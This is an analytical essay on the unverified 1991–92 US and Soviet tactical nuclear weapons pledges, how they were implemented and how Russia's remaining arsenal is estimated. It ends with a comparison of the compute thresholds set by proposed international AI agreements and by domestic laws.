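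The cuts covered the smallest weapons, despite the difficulty of checking them. Both governments promised to destroy every nuclear artillery shell, and the Soviet Union also promised to destroy every nuclear mine. They kept mainly weapons that need an aircraft or a ship to deliver them. Sokov and Potter credit Bush with a cut of about two-thirds in nuclear bombs, but Cheney's 28 September order to the armed forces contains no such cut. A few weeks after Bush's speech, NATO ministers agreed to reduce the bombs in Europe, which may account for the difference.

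Complete elimination would also have made violations easier to prove, as it did under the INF Treaty. Under the 1991–92 cuts, finding a naval warhead in storage would not have proved a violation, because both countries were allowed to keep some.

The earlier treaties offered no model for destroying warheads. START did not require it, and the Pentagon gave two reasons in its fact sheet: warheads can't be delivered once their launchers are gone, and it makes little sense to require their destruction when the treaty neither limits their number nor bans their production. The first reason doesn't hold for artillery. The US Army was keeping its howitzers, which also fired conventional shells, so its pledge would have had no effect unless it destroyed the nuclear shells themselves.

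The pledges were vaguest about totals. Neither government said how many tactical warheads it had, so outsiders could not convert a promised share into a number. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) calculated that Gorbachev's unilateral measures would destroy or move to central storage almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads. Estimates of the Soviet stock at the time ranged from about 15,000 to almost 22,000, so three-quarters of it could be anywhere from about 11,250 to 16,500 warheads. The difference of more than 5,000 is larger than the American stock of shells and Lance warheads that Bush had promised to destroy.

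### Dispersed weapons and lack of time

One well-documented American motive was the fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bush wanted rapid action on short-range systems because republics trying to leave the Soviet Union were unstable, and because such systems could serve as weapons of terror. Christopher Paine and Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had organised the Black Sea experiment. They explained in *So Little Time, So Many Weapons, So Much to Do* that Soviet tactical warheads were kept in separate stores in the republics or with army units in the field, outside the tighter controls on strategic missiles.

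How far Moscow shared this fear is less certain. Sokov and Potter call control over weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus a "paramount concern" for the Soviet leadership, and mention a failed attempt by the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement, to seize nuclear weapons. Bidgood and Revill find it unclear whether such worries affected the Soviet reply. Sokov and Potter's view is more convincing, because the Soviet army had begun removing tactical weapons from most of the republics before Bush spoke. It is unlikely to have started such a large and expensive job if it had thought the weapons were safe where they were.

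This fear explains the hurry and why shells and mines came first. It does not explain the lack of inspections well, because a government worried about stray warheads has good reason to want a list of them.

Lack of time is a better explanation, at least for the autumn of 1991. The START negotiations took nine years, from 1982 to 1991, and the treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. Gorbachev answered Bush's speech in eight days, but the Soviet Union lasted less than three months after that. If Bush had insisted on a treaty first, the two sides would probably still have been negotiating definitions when the Soviet Union dissolved.

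Bush administration officials also argued that verification arrangements would only slow the process down. Paine and Cochran accepted that this had been true of earlier treaties, which took long negotiations over each provision. They replied that the two countries had already decided on the cuts, so inspections could be added afterwards without delaying anything, and that the important measures would take only months to set up.

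The slowness of dismantlement supports their argument. Soviet officials said in October 1991 that withdrawing and dismantling their short-range weapons could take nine years without foreign money and technical help. The Soviet Union lacked storage space in Russia, and officials expected some tactical warheads to remain dispersed until 2000. Bush could announce cuts quickly, but the Soviet Union would need years to carry out its own, which left plenty of time for inspectors to arrive.

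### Low military value, allies and budgets

The United States could also act without inspections because it no longer wanted many of these weapons. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought nuclear artillery shells were a waste of money, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*, and Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had long favoured banning ship-launched cruise missiles. Some in the navy already wanted nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles off its surface ships. By August 1991 the government had dropped plans to modernise its nuclear shells and tactical ballistic missiles. The Gulf War earlier that year had shown how much precise conventional weapons could do, which may have reduced the need for nuclear ones.

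Cheney was less convinced, because he and his staff considered tactical weapons based abroad essential for reassuring allies. But as Koch put it, "'No' was not an option", because Bush obviously meant to go ahead.

If a government doesn't need a weapon, it loses little by giving it up, even if the other side cheats. The Pentagon made this argument almost openly in a statement of 29 September, saying that the initiative "does not depend on our knowing how many weapons the Soviets have". Officials added that the Soviet government knew it had far more than it needed. These remarks are the clearest evidence that Washington wanted Soviet reductions but did not make its own conditional on them.

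In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early test several theories against the record and conclude that nobody can fully understand the initiatives without looking at Bush himself. They rely on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people take bigger risks when they see themselves as facing a loss. Bush did reject Cheney's cautious first plan, but his generals valued the weapons so little that it is hard to say how much risk he thought he was taking.

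Allies added to the pressure for cuts. Sokov and Potter mention anti-nuclear feeling in Germany and South Korea, and calls were growing within NATO to withdraw the ground-launched weapons. New Zealand had barred visits by American warships because the navy would not confirm or deny that they carried nuclear weapons. Japan officially demanded that ships carrying nuclear weapons stay out of its harbours, though hundreds came in without declaring them. Withdrawing the weapons would remove most of these objections, and allies would benefit even if no Soviet inspectors checked the withdrawal.

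Money mattered on both sides. The US federal deficit had reached $200 billion by 1990, and Robert Gates, then the deputy national security adviser, recalled Bush asking whether any military change would save money and show that the world had changed. Yet the large savings came from strategic missiles. The Pentagon put the total cost of the three missile programmes Bush cut back or cancelled at about $20 billion. It had committed less than $3 billion of that, and warned that ending the contracts would also cost money. In Moscow, an official in the Communist Party's defence industry department estimated that all of Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Bidgood and Revill convert this to $263 million and call it a significant part of the military budget.

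Allied and budget pressure therefore helps to explain why the cuts were so deep, but does little to explain why nobody inspected them. Inspections would also have cost money, but probably not enough for cost to be the deciding factor.

### Gorbachev's offer of a verifiable treaty

Gorbachev's reply went further than Bush's speech by proposing negotiations on a legally binding and verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, according to Sokov and Potter. The United States was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon broke up.

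Bidgood and Revill don't list a treaty on tactical weapons among Gorbachev's proposals, though they do record his suggestion that both countries jointly destroy all their tactical naval weapons and move bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft into central storage. But Sokov worked at the Soviet foreign ministry at the time and took part in the START negotiations, so he was well placed to know what Moscow was offering. There is also other evidence of Soviet interest. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, by Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, describes plans for a committee of ministries and republics that would oversee the unilateral cuts and prepare positions for negotiations. Paine and Cochran reported that a senior Soviet arms expert visiting Washington that October complained that the Bush administration was "trying to avoid institutionalization of the warhead elimination process". He said that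 Soviet negotiators had wanted the INF Treaty and START to require the elimination of warheads, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations had discouraged this.

American officials explained their reluctance less fully. One likely reason is that inspections would have had to be mutual, which meant letting Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants. Paine and Cochran believed some officials wanted to avoid limits on how the United States handled nuclear materials and produced warheads. The US government had also declined Gorbachev's request for formal negotiations on ending production of nuclear material for weapons, even though its own production had stopped and Soviet reactors were still making plutonium.

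The navy already opposed Soviet inspections aboard its ships, and Cheney's civilian staff had just spared the stored cruise-missile warheads from cuts the Joint Chiefs had planned. A treaty on the terms Gorbachev suggested would have reopened the question of whether to cut those warheads.

This evidence doesn't prove that a treaty was within reach. Gorbachev risked little by offering to negotiate, and he badly wanted to raise his standing with Bush as his position at home weakened. Soviet generals might have objected once they learned which of their buildings foreign inspectors would enter. The CIA also doubted that Gorbachev could carry out even his unilateral pledges, and expected the Soviet Union to ask for American help. But the United States never tested how much inspection the Soviet Union would accept.

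### The dispute over verifying dismantlement

At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter asked Cheney whether verification was still a basic principle of American arms control. Cheney answered that the government was always concerned about verification but could tell whether the Soviets were responding. He pointed to freer debate and information in the Soviet Union, its collapsing economy and the twelve kinds of on-site inspection in START. He expected further talks on destroying weapons safely to be "more a sharing of information than it would be a treaty".

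Paine and Cochran thought these were weak reasons. START's inspectors had no right to watch anyone dismantle a warhead. They also thought a collapsing economy made it more likely that someone would sell weapon material for hard currency. They found the administration's sudden indifference to verification odd. In 1990, when the Senate was considering a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, the administration had insisted on data that American inspectors had gathered or confirmed themselves.

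Their own plan began with the two governments declaring their stocks, which inspectors would then check. Every warhead would get a tag, and those not deployed would go into storage under joint or international safeguards. One kind of tag needed very little equipment. In about five minutes, inspectors could make a plastic cast of a small area of the warhead's casing, whose surface is unique. When the warhead came up for destruction months or years later, they could make a new cast and compare it with the first to confirm that it was the same warhead.

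This would have shown whether the Soviet side had destroyed the warheads on its list, but not whether the list was complete. A cast of the casing also would not have revealed what was inside. Paine and Cochran argued that a count would still make it harder for a breakaway republic to take over weapons, or for a later Russian government to put them back into service.

American and Soviet specialists discussed similar steps at an unofficial workshop in Washington in October 1991. The Soviet group included a deputy minister responsible for the nuclear industry and the scientific director of one of the two Soviet weapons laboratories. The participants wanted each government to declare how many weapons of each kind it would dismantle and how much nuclear material they contained. The Soviet participants thought tagging and sealing should start as soon as possible, even while the weapons were deployed,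 with regular visits to check that none had moved. The US Energy Department barred scientists from its own weapons laboratories from attending, and only one defied the ban.

At the end of October, Bush and Gorbachev agreed to create two working groups as a substitute for inspections. The groups would keep each government informed about the other's cuts and discuss further proposals. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders Approve Ways to Verify Arms Cutbacks* described them as a means of verification, but American officials warned against overstating their importance. The groups could ask for explanations, which might reveal inconsistencies, but without agreed totals or a right to visit sites, they could not establish whether the answers were true.

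In November Congress approved up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union store and destroy its warheads and prevent their spread. Before spending any of it, the president had to certify that the recipient was helping the United States verify the destruction. Paine and Cochran doubted that he could get the necessary information unless the United States accepted inspections in return. The White House neither supported nor opposed the programme during the Senate debate.

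### What was technical and what was chosen

Sokov had earlier named the difficulty of verification as one of the main reasons for choosing declarations over a treaty. How far he is right depends on the kind of verification. Declaring totals requires no special technology, so leaving them out was a choice. The United States had never published the size of its arsenal. On 1 October a Pentagon spokesman refused to say how many naval tactical weapons it would keep, two days after officials had urged the Soviet government to publish its numbers.

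The two governments could also have tagged and sealed the warheads they were giving up, and watched them go into storage and on to the dismantling plant. The methods existed, and Soviet specialists wanted to use them. The obstacles were mostly political, because this would have taken months of negotiation and some access to secret plants. But inspectors in 1991 also had no agreed equipment for confirming that a sealed container held a real warhead without learning about its design. The governments could have started work on that equipment sooner, but they couldn't have had it ready for the first withdrawals.

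Nobody could have confirmed that the Soviet list was complete. Several competing military organisations held the warheads, along with the ministry that built them, and Paine and Cochran suspected that Moscow had no accurate inventory. Outside estimates differed by thousands of warheads.

So verification was technically very hard for undeclared warheads and manageable for declared ones, but the governments checked neither. Lack of time excuses much of this in late 1991. It is a weaker excuse from 1992 on, because Bush and Yeltsin negotiated START II, another treaty on strategic weapons, and signed it in January 1993. They could reuse START's inspection rules for that treaty, while tactical warheads would have required new rules, which they did not open negotiations to write.

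## What happened to the 1991–92 pledges without inspections?

As far as outsiders can tell, the United States and Russia carried out most of what they pledged. The American cuts ended in 2003 and the Russian ones probably a few years later. But Russia has never said how many tactical warheads it had in 1991 or how many it has now, so every figure for its reductions is either a percentage of an unknown total or an outside estimate.

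### Withdrawal and dismantlement

The United States withdrew the weapons within months but took more than a decade to dismantle them. According to the Congressional Research Service, by mid-1992 it had brought back its land-based weapons from overseas, and the navy had removed its own from ships and submarines. NATO's decision to halve the number of bombs in Europe removed another 700. Dismantling took longer because the Pantex Plant in Texas could handle only a limited number of warheads at a time. Sokov and Potter report that the government had planned to finish by 1998 but extended the deadline twice.

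American officials disclosed a good deal about this work. In May 2010 the government published the size of its whole stockpile for each year since 1962 and the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1994. Klotz, Koch and Miller, who had all held senior posts at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, point to this disclosure in *Unfinished Business* (2011), but acknowledge that the United States, like Russia, had not published the number or locations of its tactical weapons. No Russian inspector had checked the American figures either.

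The Soviet withdrawal was also fast. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the army had probably removed its tactical nuclear weapons from Eastern Europe and the Caucasus before Bush spoke, and that it removed them from the Baltic states and Central Asia by the end of 1991 and from Ukraine and Belarus by late spring 1992. This was years sooner than Soviet officials had expected. The record inside Russia is less certain. By some estimates, the navy had taken its weapons off its ships by the end of 1993, while the army and air force kept theirs in the field until 1996 or 1997.

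### Russia's 75 per cent

Russia has reported its progress only in percentages. It began exchanging these figures with NATO in 1997, but the exchange stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999. In April 2004, at a meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Russian delegation said Russia had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75 per cent. It called the work "almost complete" and blamed the delay on a shortage of money and dismantling capacity. Six months later, the foreign ministry said Russia did not consider itself bound by the pledges, which it described as a gesture of goodwill.

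The dismantling seems to have continued anyway. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, head of the defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looks after nuclear weapons, announced that Russia had finished eliminating its ground-launched warheads. This was the only category that the delegation had listed as incomplete in 2004. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia probably completed its pledges two or three years after disowning them. In February 2018 the foreign ministry changed its position again, saying that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today".

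Verkhovtsev also said that the pledges had required a cut of only 64 per cent, so that Russia had done more than it promised. The overall percentage depends on the mix of weapons, because Yeltsin's pledges set different fractions for different types:

overall cut = ground-launched share + (naval share ÷ 3) + (remaining share ÷ 2)

If a fifth of the warheads were naval, for example, about 35 per cent must have been ground-launched to give 64 per cent. Those shares would give 64 per cent whatever the total was, so the percentage can't show how many warheads were left.

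Some analysts also doubt that Russia destroyed all its ground-launched warheads, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American research institute. In current estimates, Kristensen and colleagues still assign warheads to Russia's ground-based missiles, mainly the Iskander, which can also carry conventional warheads. Russia may have destroyed the old missile warheads and later supplied new ones, or it may have kept some of the old ones. In 2018, however, Sokov and Potter saw no reason to believe that Iskanders were deployed with nuclear warheads.

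### The meaning of "central storage"

Both countries had promised to put some of their withdrawn weapons into central storage, but soon found that they understood the phrase differently. American officials took it to mean a site far from the bases where the delivery vehicles were, while Russian officials took it to mean any store run by the 12th Main Directorate, wherever it was. Many of these stores are on military bases, including naval bases used by ships and submarines that can fire nuclear weapons.

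Suppose a crew unloads a nuclear cruise missile from a submarine and the directorate locks its warhead in a bunker at the same port. Russia has kept its promise as it understood it, but not as the Americans read it, because the crew could reload the missile without bringing the warhead from another part of the country. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 40 permanent nuclear storage sites, only about 10 of them national-level central sites. Warheads at any of the other 30 or so could meet the Russian definition but not the American one.

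The dispute was about what the promise meant, so inspectors could not have settled it. Treaty negotiators probably would have settled it, because they would have had to agree on a definition before inspectors could apply it. START specified when an unfinished silo began to count as a launcher, but the 1991–92 speeches contained no comparable rule for storage.

Neither country gave up the option of sending stored weapons back to sea. The United States kept the ability to return nuclear weapons to its aircraft carriers and submarines until policy reviews in 1994 and 2001 changed this. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia could redeploy its naval weapons "if necessary". In December 2024 President Vladimir Putin called for keeping non-strategic nuclear forces on constant alert, but did not make clear whether he meant the launchers or the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that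 Russia normally keeps warheads on its tactical launchers.

### Estimating what remains

Without declared totals, analysts have had to build their estimates from official remarks, satellite images, and knowledge of which units could use nuclear weapons. The results for the Soviet Union and then Russia have varied widely:

| Year | Source of the estimate | Tactical warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Various analysts | 15,000 to almost 22,000 |
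| Early 2000s | Sokov and Potter, from others' estimates | About 5,000, of which about 2,000 operational |
| 2009 | US government telegram | 3,000 to more than 5,000 |
| 2011 | James Miller, a US defence official | 2,000–4,000 |
| 2012 | Igor Sutyagin, an independent analyst | 1,000 active |
| 2021–25 | US defence intelligence and State Department | 1,000–2,000 |
| 2025 | Federation of American Scientists | 1,477 |
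| March 2026 | US Strategic Command | Up to 2,000 |
| 2026 | Kristensen and colleagues | About 1,794 |

The fall in estimates from 2,000–4,000 to 1,000–2,000 may partly reflect a change of sources rather than Russian cuts. Miller attributed his figure to non-governmental estimates, while the later range came from American intelligence agencies. Analysts also disagree about whether to count retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. In a Senate debate (Congressional Record, 2010), one speaker answered an estimate of about 2,000 warheads with a figure of 5,390, which he said were operational.

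Some estimates may also depend on Russia's own claim of a 75 per cent reduction. In 2012 the Carnegie Endowment put the stock at 3,700–5,400 warheads, about 2,000 of them deliverable, down at least 75 per cent from 15,000–21,700 in 1991. A quarter of the 1991 range is 3,750–5,425, which is so close to the 2012 estimate that the estimate probably came from applying Russia's percentage to that range. If so, it can't be used to check the percentage.

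The newest estimate has a similar weakness. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), updated in April, still gives the previous figure of 1,477 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues have since raised their figure by 317, or 21 per cent, in the Nuclear Notebook, a regular column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The increase was not based on observations of new weapons.

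Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of Russia's tactical warheads mainly because of a statement to Congress in March 2026 by Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. He put the Russian arsenal at approximately 4,600 warheads: 2,600 strategic and up to 2,000 for regional use. The command had never disclosed its internal estimate before, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. Kristensen and colleagues could match the strategic figure from their own count. They raised their tactical figure to near what they had published in 2023, which brought their total closer to Correll's. They stopped short of 2,000 because they took "approximately" and "up to" to mean that the real numbers were lower.

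The Pentagon had already used Correll's upper limit in 2018. Strategic Command predicted in 2020 that Russia's stock of tactical weapons would grow considerably, and in 2022 there were rumours that it might double by 2030. But in 2026 the State Department reported "as-yet no indications of a large-scale increase". An upper limit can still turn into an estimate as officials repeat it. In April an Air Force general, Gebara (2026), told a House committee that Russia had "approximately 2,000" tactical weapons.

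Kristensen and colleagues themselves warn that government and independent analysts can end up citing each other in a circle, and that much of the public information comes from the American military, which tends to prefer higher, worst-case figures. The Notebook's new total and Correll's statement therefore should not count as two independent findings.

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk since 1991, from about 7,000 warheads to 1,000, but it has grown relative to the size of the arsenal. The highest estimate in 1991 was less than one and a half times the lowest, while the top of the recent official American range is twice the bottom. This uncertainty is large enough that even whether the arsenal has grown or shrunk is open to dispute. In 2018, American officials said that Russia had increased its tactical arsenal over the previous decade, while Kristensen found that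 it had shrunk by about a third.

### How deep the cuts were

Even with errors this large in the estimates, Russia's arsenal almost certainly shrank enormously. If Russia had 15,000 warheads in 1991, the lowest estimate, and has 2,000 now, it has cut 13,000, or 87 per cent. If it had 22,000 and has 1,000 left, it has cut 21,000, or 95 per cent. The cuts could have been small only if nearly every analyst is wrong by many thousands of warheads, and Russia would have had to store, guard and maintain any they missed.

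Sokov and Potter judge the initiatives a success. They credit the initiatives with eliminating or retiring at least 25,000 tactical weapons on the two sides together, more than any treaty has, and note that changes in the political climate did not reverse the cuts. Their total seems to be at the high end, because reaching it requires starting from the largest Soviet estimate, counting Russian reductions down to about 2,000, and adding roughly 5,000 American weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) puts the number withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000 and still calls these the deepest nuclear reductions to date.

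NTI adds that it is hard to establish whether the two countries complied, whether the cuts are irreversible, and whether the governments intend to maintain them. Klotz, Koch and Miller write that serious questions about Russia's implementation arose "almost from the outset". Their complaint and Sokov and Potter's praise can both be right, because the estimates show that Russia got rid of most of its tactical weapons, but not whether it destroyed a third of its naval warheads, as promised, or only a quarter.

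It is also hard to say how many of these cuts the pledges caused. The Congressional Research Service says Russia may have timed its eliminations to match the planned retirement of older weapons. If so, some warheads would have been eliminated without the pledges, perhaps more slowly. The pledges probably made the most difference to the withdrawals of 1991 and 1992, when the army had to move weapons out of republics that were becoming separate countries.

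### Lebed's missing devices

Alexander Lebed's claim about portable nuclear devices raised a different problem, because the weapons might never have been on any list. Lebed, who was secretary of Russia's Security Council for a few months in 1996, said he had ordered a search for them. In May 1997 he told visiting members of the US Congress that the search had found only 48 of 132 devices, leaving 84 missing. That September he told an American television programme that more than 100 of about 250 were not under the armed forces' control.

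The Russian government rejected this at once. The atomic energy ministry denied that the Soviet Union had ever built such devices, and the military insisted that all its nuclear weapons were secure and accounted for. Alexei Yablokov, a former environmental adviser to Yeltsin, then said that the devices had existed but belonged to the KGB. If so, the military could have accounted for every weapon on its books without knowing about the KGB's. In 2001 Putin dismissed the stories as legends.

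Lebed's evidence was weak. His numbers changed between interviews, he never produced documents, and he later withdrew the claim. Gaps in an inventory also don't necessarily mean that weapons are missing, because the army was moving thousands of warheads in 1991 and 1992 and might have dismantled some without recording it properly.

A total declared in 1991 would have helped with part of this. If the army had listed 132 portable mines by serial number, inspectors could have looked for each one or for proof that it had been destroyed. But even if they had found all 132, anyone who believed Yablokov would have answered that the KGB's devices were never on the army's list, and the inspectors could not have proved otherwise.

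The claim is still unresolved, but it is less alarming now. Small nuclear weapons need regular maintenance and replacement parts, so a device lost in the early 1990s would probably no longer work as designed, though its nuclear material would still be dangerous.

### Warheads in Belarus

Russia removed its tactical warheads from Belarus in 1992 and now says it has sent some back. In March 2023 Putin announced that Russia had adapted ten Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear weapons and supplied Iskander launchers. That December the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said the shipments of nuclear weapons were complete, and he later said "several dozen" were in Belarus.

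Satellite images support part of this account. At an old Soviet nuclear depot near Asipovichy, builders have added four layers of security fencing, a new guarded entrance, air-defence positions, and a railway line that connects to the Iskander sites. Nearby buildings now have radiation indicators. But the railway and its loading platform were still unfinished in March 2026, more than two years after Lukashenko said the warheads had arrived. Kristensen and colleagues found no conclusive public evidence that any warheads were there. The aircraft might instead collect their bombs in Russia.

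Governments usually have a reason to hide weapons they have promised to remove. Here two governments wanted others to believe the weapons were present, and outsiders still could not confirm that they were. The images are good evidence only that Belarus is preparing to store warheads.

### Later attempts at a treaty

Gorbachev had offered to negotiate a treaty on tactical nuclear weapons when the United States did not want one. By the mid-1990s the two countries' positions had reversed. NATO had once relied on tactical nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet army's conventional superiority in Europe. Russia now considered its conventional forces weaker than NATO's and valued tactical nuclear weapons for the same reason. Sokov and Potter think the 1991–92 initiatives would have been impossible a few years earlier or later.

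New START, signed in 2010, left out tactical nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (2010) attributes this to lack of time and recommends ratifying the treaty before negotiating on tactical weapons. The U.S. Senate's *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) consented to ratification but required the president to certify that, within a year of the treaty's entry into force, the United States would seek talks with Russia on reducing tactical weapons "in a verifiable manner". The president also had to report every year on why there was no agreement yet. The senators acknowledged that the United States had found it difficult to establish how many such weapons Russia had.

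The condition could only oblige a president to ask for talks, and Russia remained free to refuse limits. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried to secure limits and failed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia wanted any new agreement to also cover American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. It has also long demanded that the United States remove its nuclear bombs from Europe.

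The United States and Russia came closest to an agreement covering tactical warheads in October 2020, a few months before New START was due to expire. The United States offered a short extension in return for a freeze on all nuclear warheads, including tactical ones. Russia said it would accept a one-year freeze if the United States added no further conditions. American officials wanted the freeze to be verifiable, which would have required the two sides to agree on what counted as a warhead and how many each had at the start. Russia refused, and the talks failed. *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a catalogue of treaties and agreements, records that the Biden administration then agreed to a five-year extension, which took effect on 3 February 2021. The extension did not limit tactical weapons.

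Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data under New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty. A day later Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out.

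American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva later that month, according to AFP's *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* (2026). But in June a Russian foreign ministry envoy said that attempts to put tactical weapons at the centre of arms control talks had no prospects, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026). The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the summit, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) described discussions about restricting the use of AI in nuclear arsenals. Afterwards the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) that the leaders had agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is a much weaker commitment than a limit on warheads.

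Strategic weapons now depend on unverified promises too. Russia says it will respect New START's limits as long as the United States does, but no inspectors check this. Outsiders still have a recent declared figure to work from, since Russia reported 1,549 deployed strategic warheads in September 2022, one below the limit. The State Department could therefore judge that Russia had probably exceeded the limit towards the end of 2025, and say with high confidence that it had not done so on a large scale. It has never been able to judge tactical warheads so precisely. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in the strategic estimates to decline as well, because there are no new declarations.

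## Where do AI agreements draw their lower limit, and why?

The main proposals for an international AI agreement would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Most also set a lower limit, below which developers would have no duties. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take, so the drafters have had to weigh caution against how much monitoring governments could carry out and the public would accept.

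### The strictest proposal

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the lowest limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval or monitoring.

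The draft would also require governments to move every group of connected or neighbouring chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. But the limit also applies to the chips' total memory, which is 1,280 gigabytes for 16 H100s. An internet café with 54 gaming computers, each with a 24-gigabyte graphics card, would apparently exceed it.

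Scher and his co-authors assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second in training. At that speed, the largest permitted private cluster, 16 H100s, would take a week to reach the reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

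The 27-billion-parameter model described earlier took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would ban a new training run of that size, which would take sixteen H100s about six and a half years. However, the draft would not ban the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, and the draft treats stopping people from using them as infeasible.

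For these older models, the draft limits further training instead. It would ban additional runs above 10^23 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Suppose a developer released the 27-billion-parameter model the day before the treaty took effect. Anyone could continue to run it, and could also fine-tune it on about 60 billion tokens without telling the inspectors:

10^22 ÷ (6 × 27 × 10^9) ≈ 6.2 × 10^10 tokens

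### Higher limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote. Developers would have to report and register runs above 10^25 FLOP. He would also ban running an AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Clusters capable of a hundredth of that speed would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running.

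*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four set compute thresholds. One of the four, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others, has the same 10^27 ban as Aguirre's proposal and requires licences from 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* describes Aguirre's lower limit as a licensing threshold too, but he asks only for reporting and registration at that point, and bases licences on how capable, general and autonomous a system is.

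They also list a ban at 10^25 FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues. In its discussion of thresholds, the proposal mentions 10^25 as an example of the initial ceilings that regulatory proposals cite, and says that crossing such a ceiling would "trigger higher scrutiny", which is weaker than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group may have intended the stricter reading.

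*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits itself to AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. It sets no FLOP threshold, but two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP. The paper avoids tying its limit to any particular chip because consumer machines may one day have the computing power of today's industrial ones. It also says governments could choose a much higher limit, such as hundreds of thousands of chips.

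| Proposal | Bans training above | Other duties on training | Limits on chips (H100-equivalents) | A new 27-billion-parameter run (3.2 × 10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Monitored facilities for clusters above 16 | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it | No figure | No figure | Below the limit |
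| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | Licence from 10^25 | Licence above about 100; ban above about 10,000 | No licence for the run, but probably one for the data centre |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Reporting and registration from 10^25 | Permission above about 1,000; ban on running a system faster than about 100,000 | No duties, unless the model is distilled from a much larger one |
| Baker and colleagues | No figure | Rules only for thousands of chips used for months | Thousands | Probably outside |

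The looser proposals would not cover the training run in this example, but they might cover the data centre where it took place. A hundred H100s would need about a year to train the model, so a developer who wanted to finish sooner would use more, and *A Narrow Path* would then require the data centre to be licensed. The campaign group ControlAI describes the same kind of licence, which would require data centres to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Under Aguirre's plan, the developer could use just under 1,000 H100s and finish in less than six weeks without having to register or get permission.

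Earlier drafts varied even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP from four different groups. The lowest comes from a draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil, which would have regulated training from 10^21. Miotti's later plan starts regulation at 10^25, ten thousand times higher. Experience may justify part of this increase, since by then the public had used many models above 10^21 without a catastrophe. But a limit that moved this far in a few years probably doesn't mark a known point of danger.

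### Thresholds in domestic law

None of the compute thresholds in force comes from a treaty, and none bans training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on the developer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used the same figure for registration. Training the 27-billion-parameter model used about a third of the compute in the EU threshold and 3 per cent of that in California's.

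These laws also cover less than a treaty would need to. Aguirre points out that the EU's Act exempts military AI and is weakly enforced against American companies. Neither law gives one government the right to inspect another's data centres, and securing that right is the main difficulty for an international agreement.

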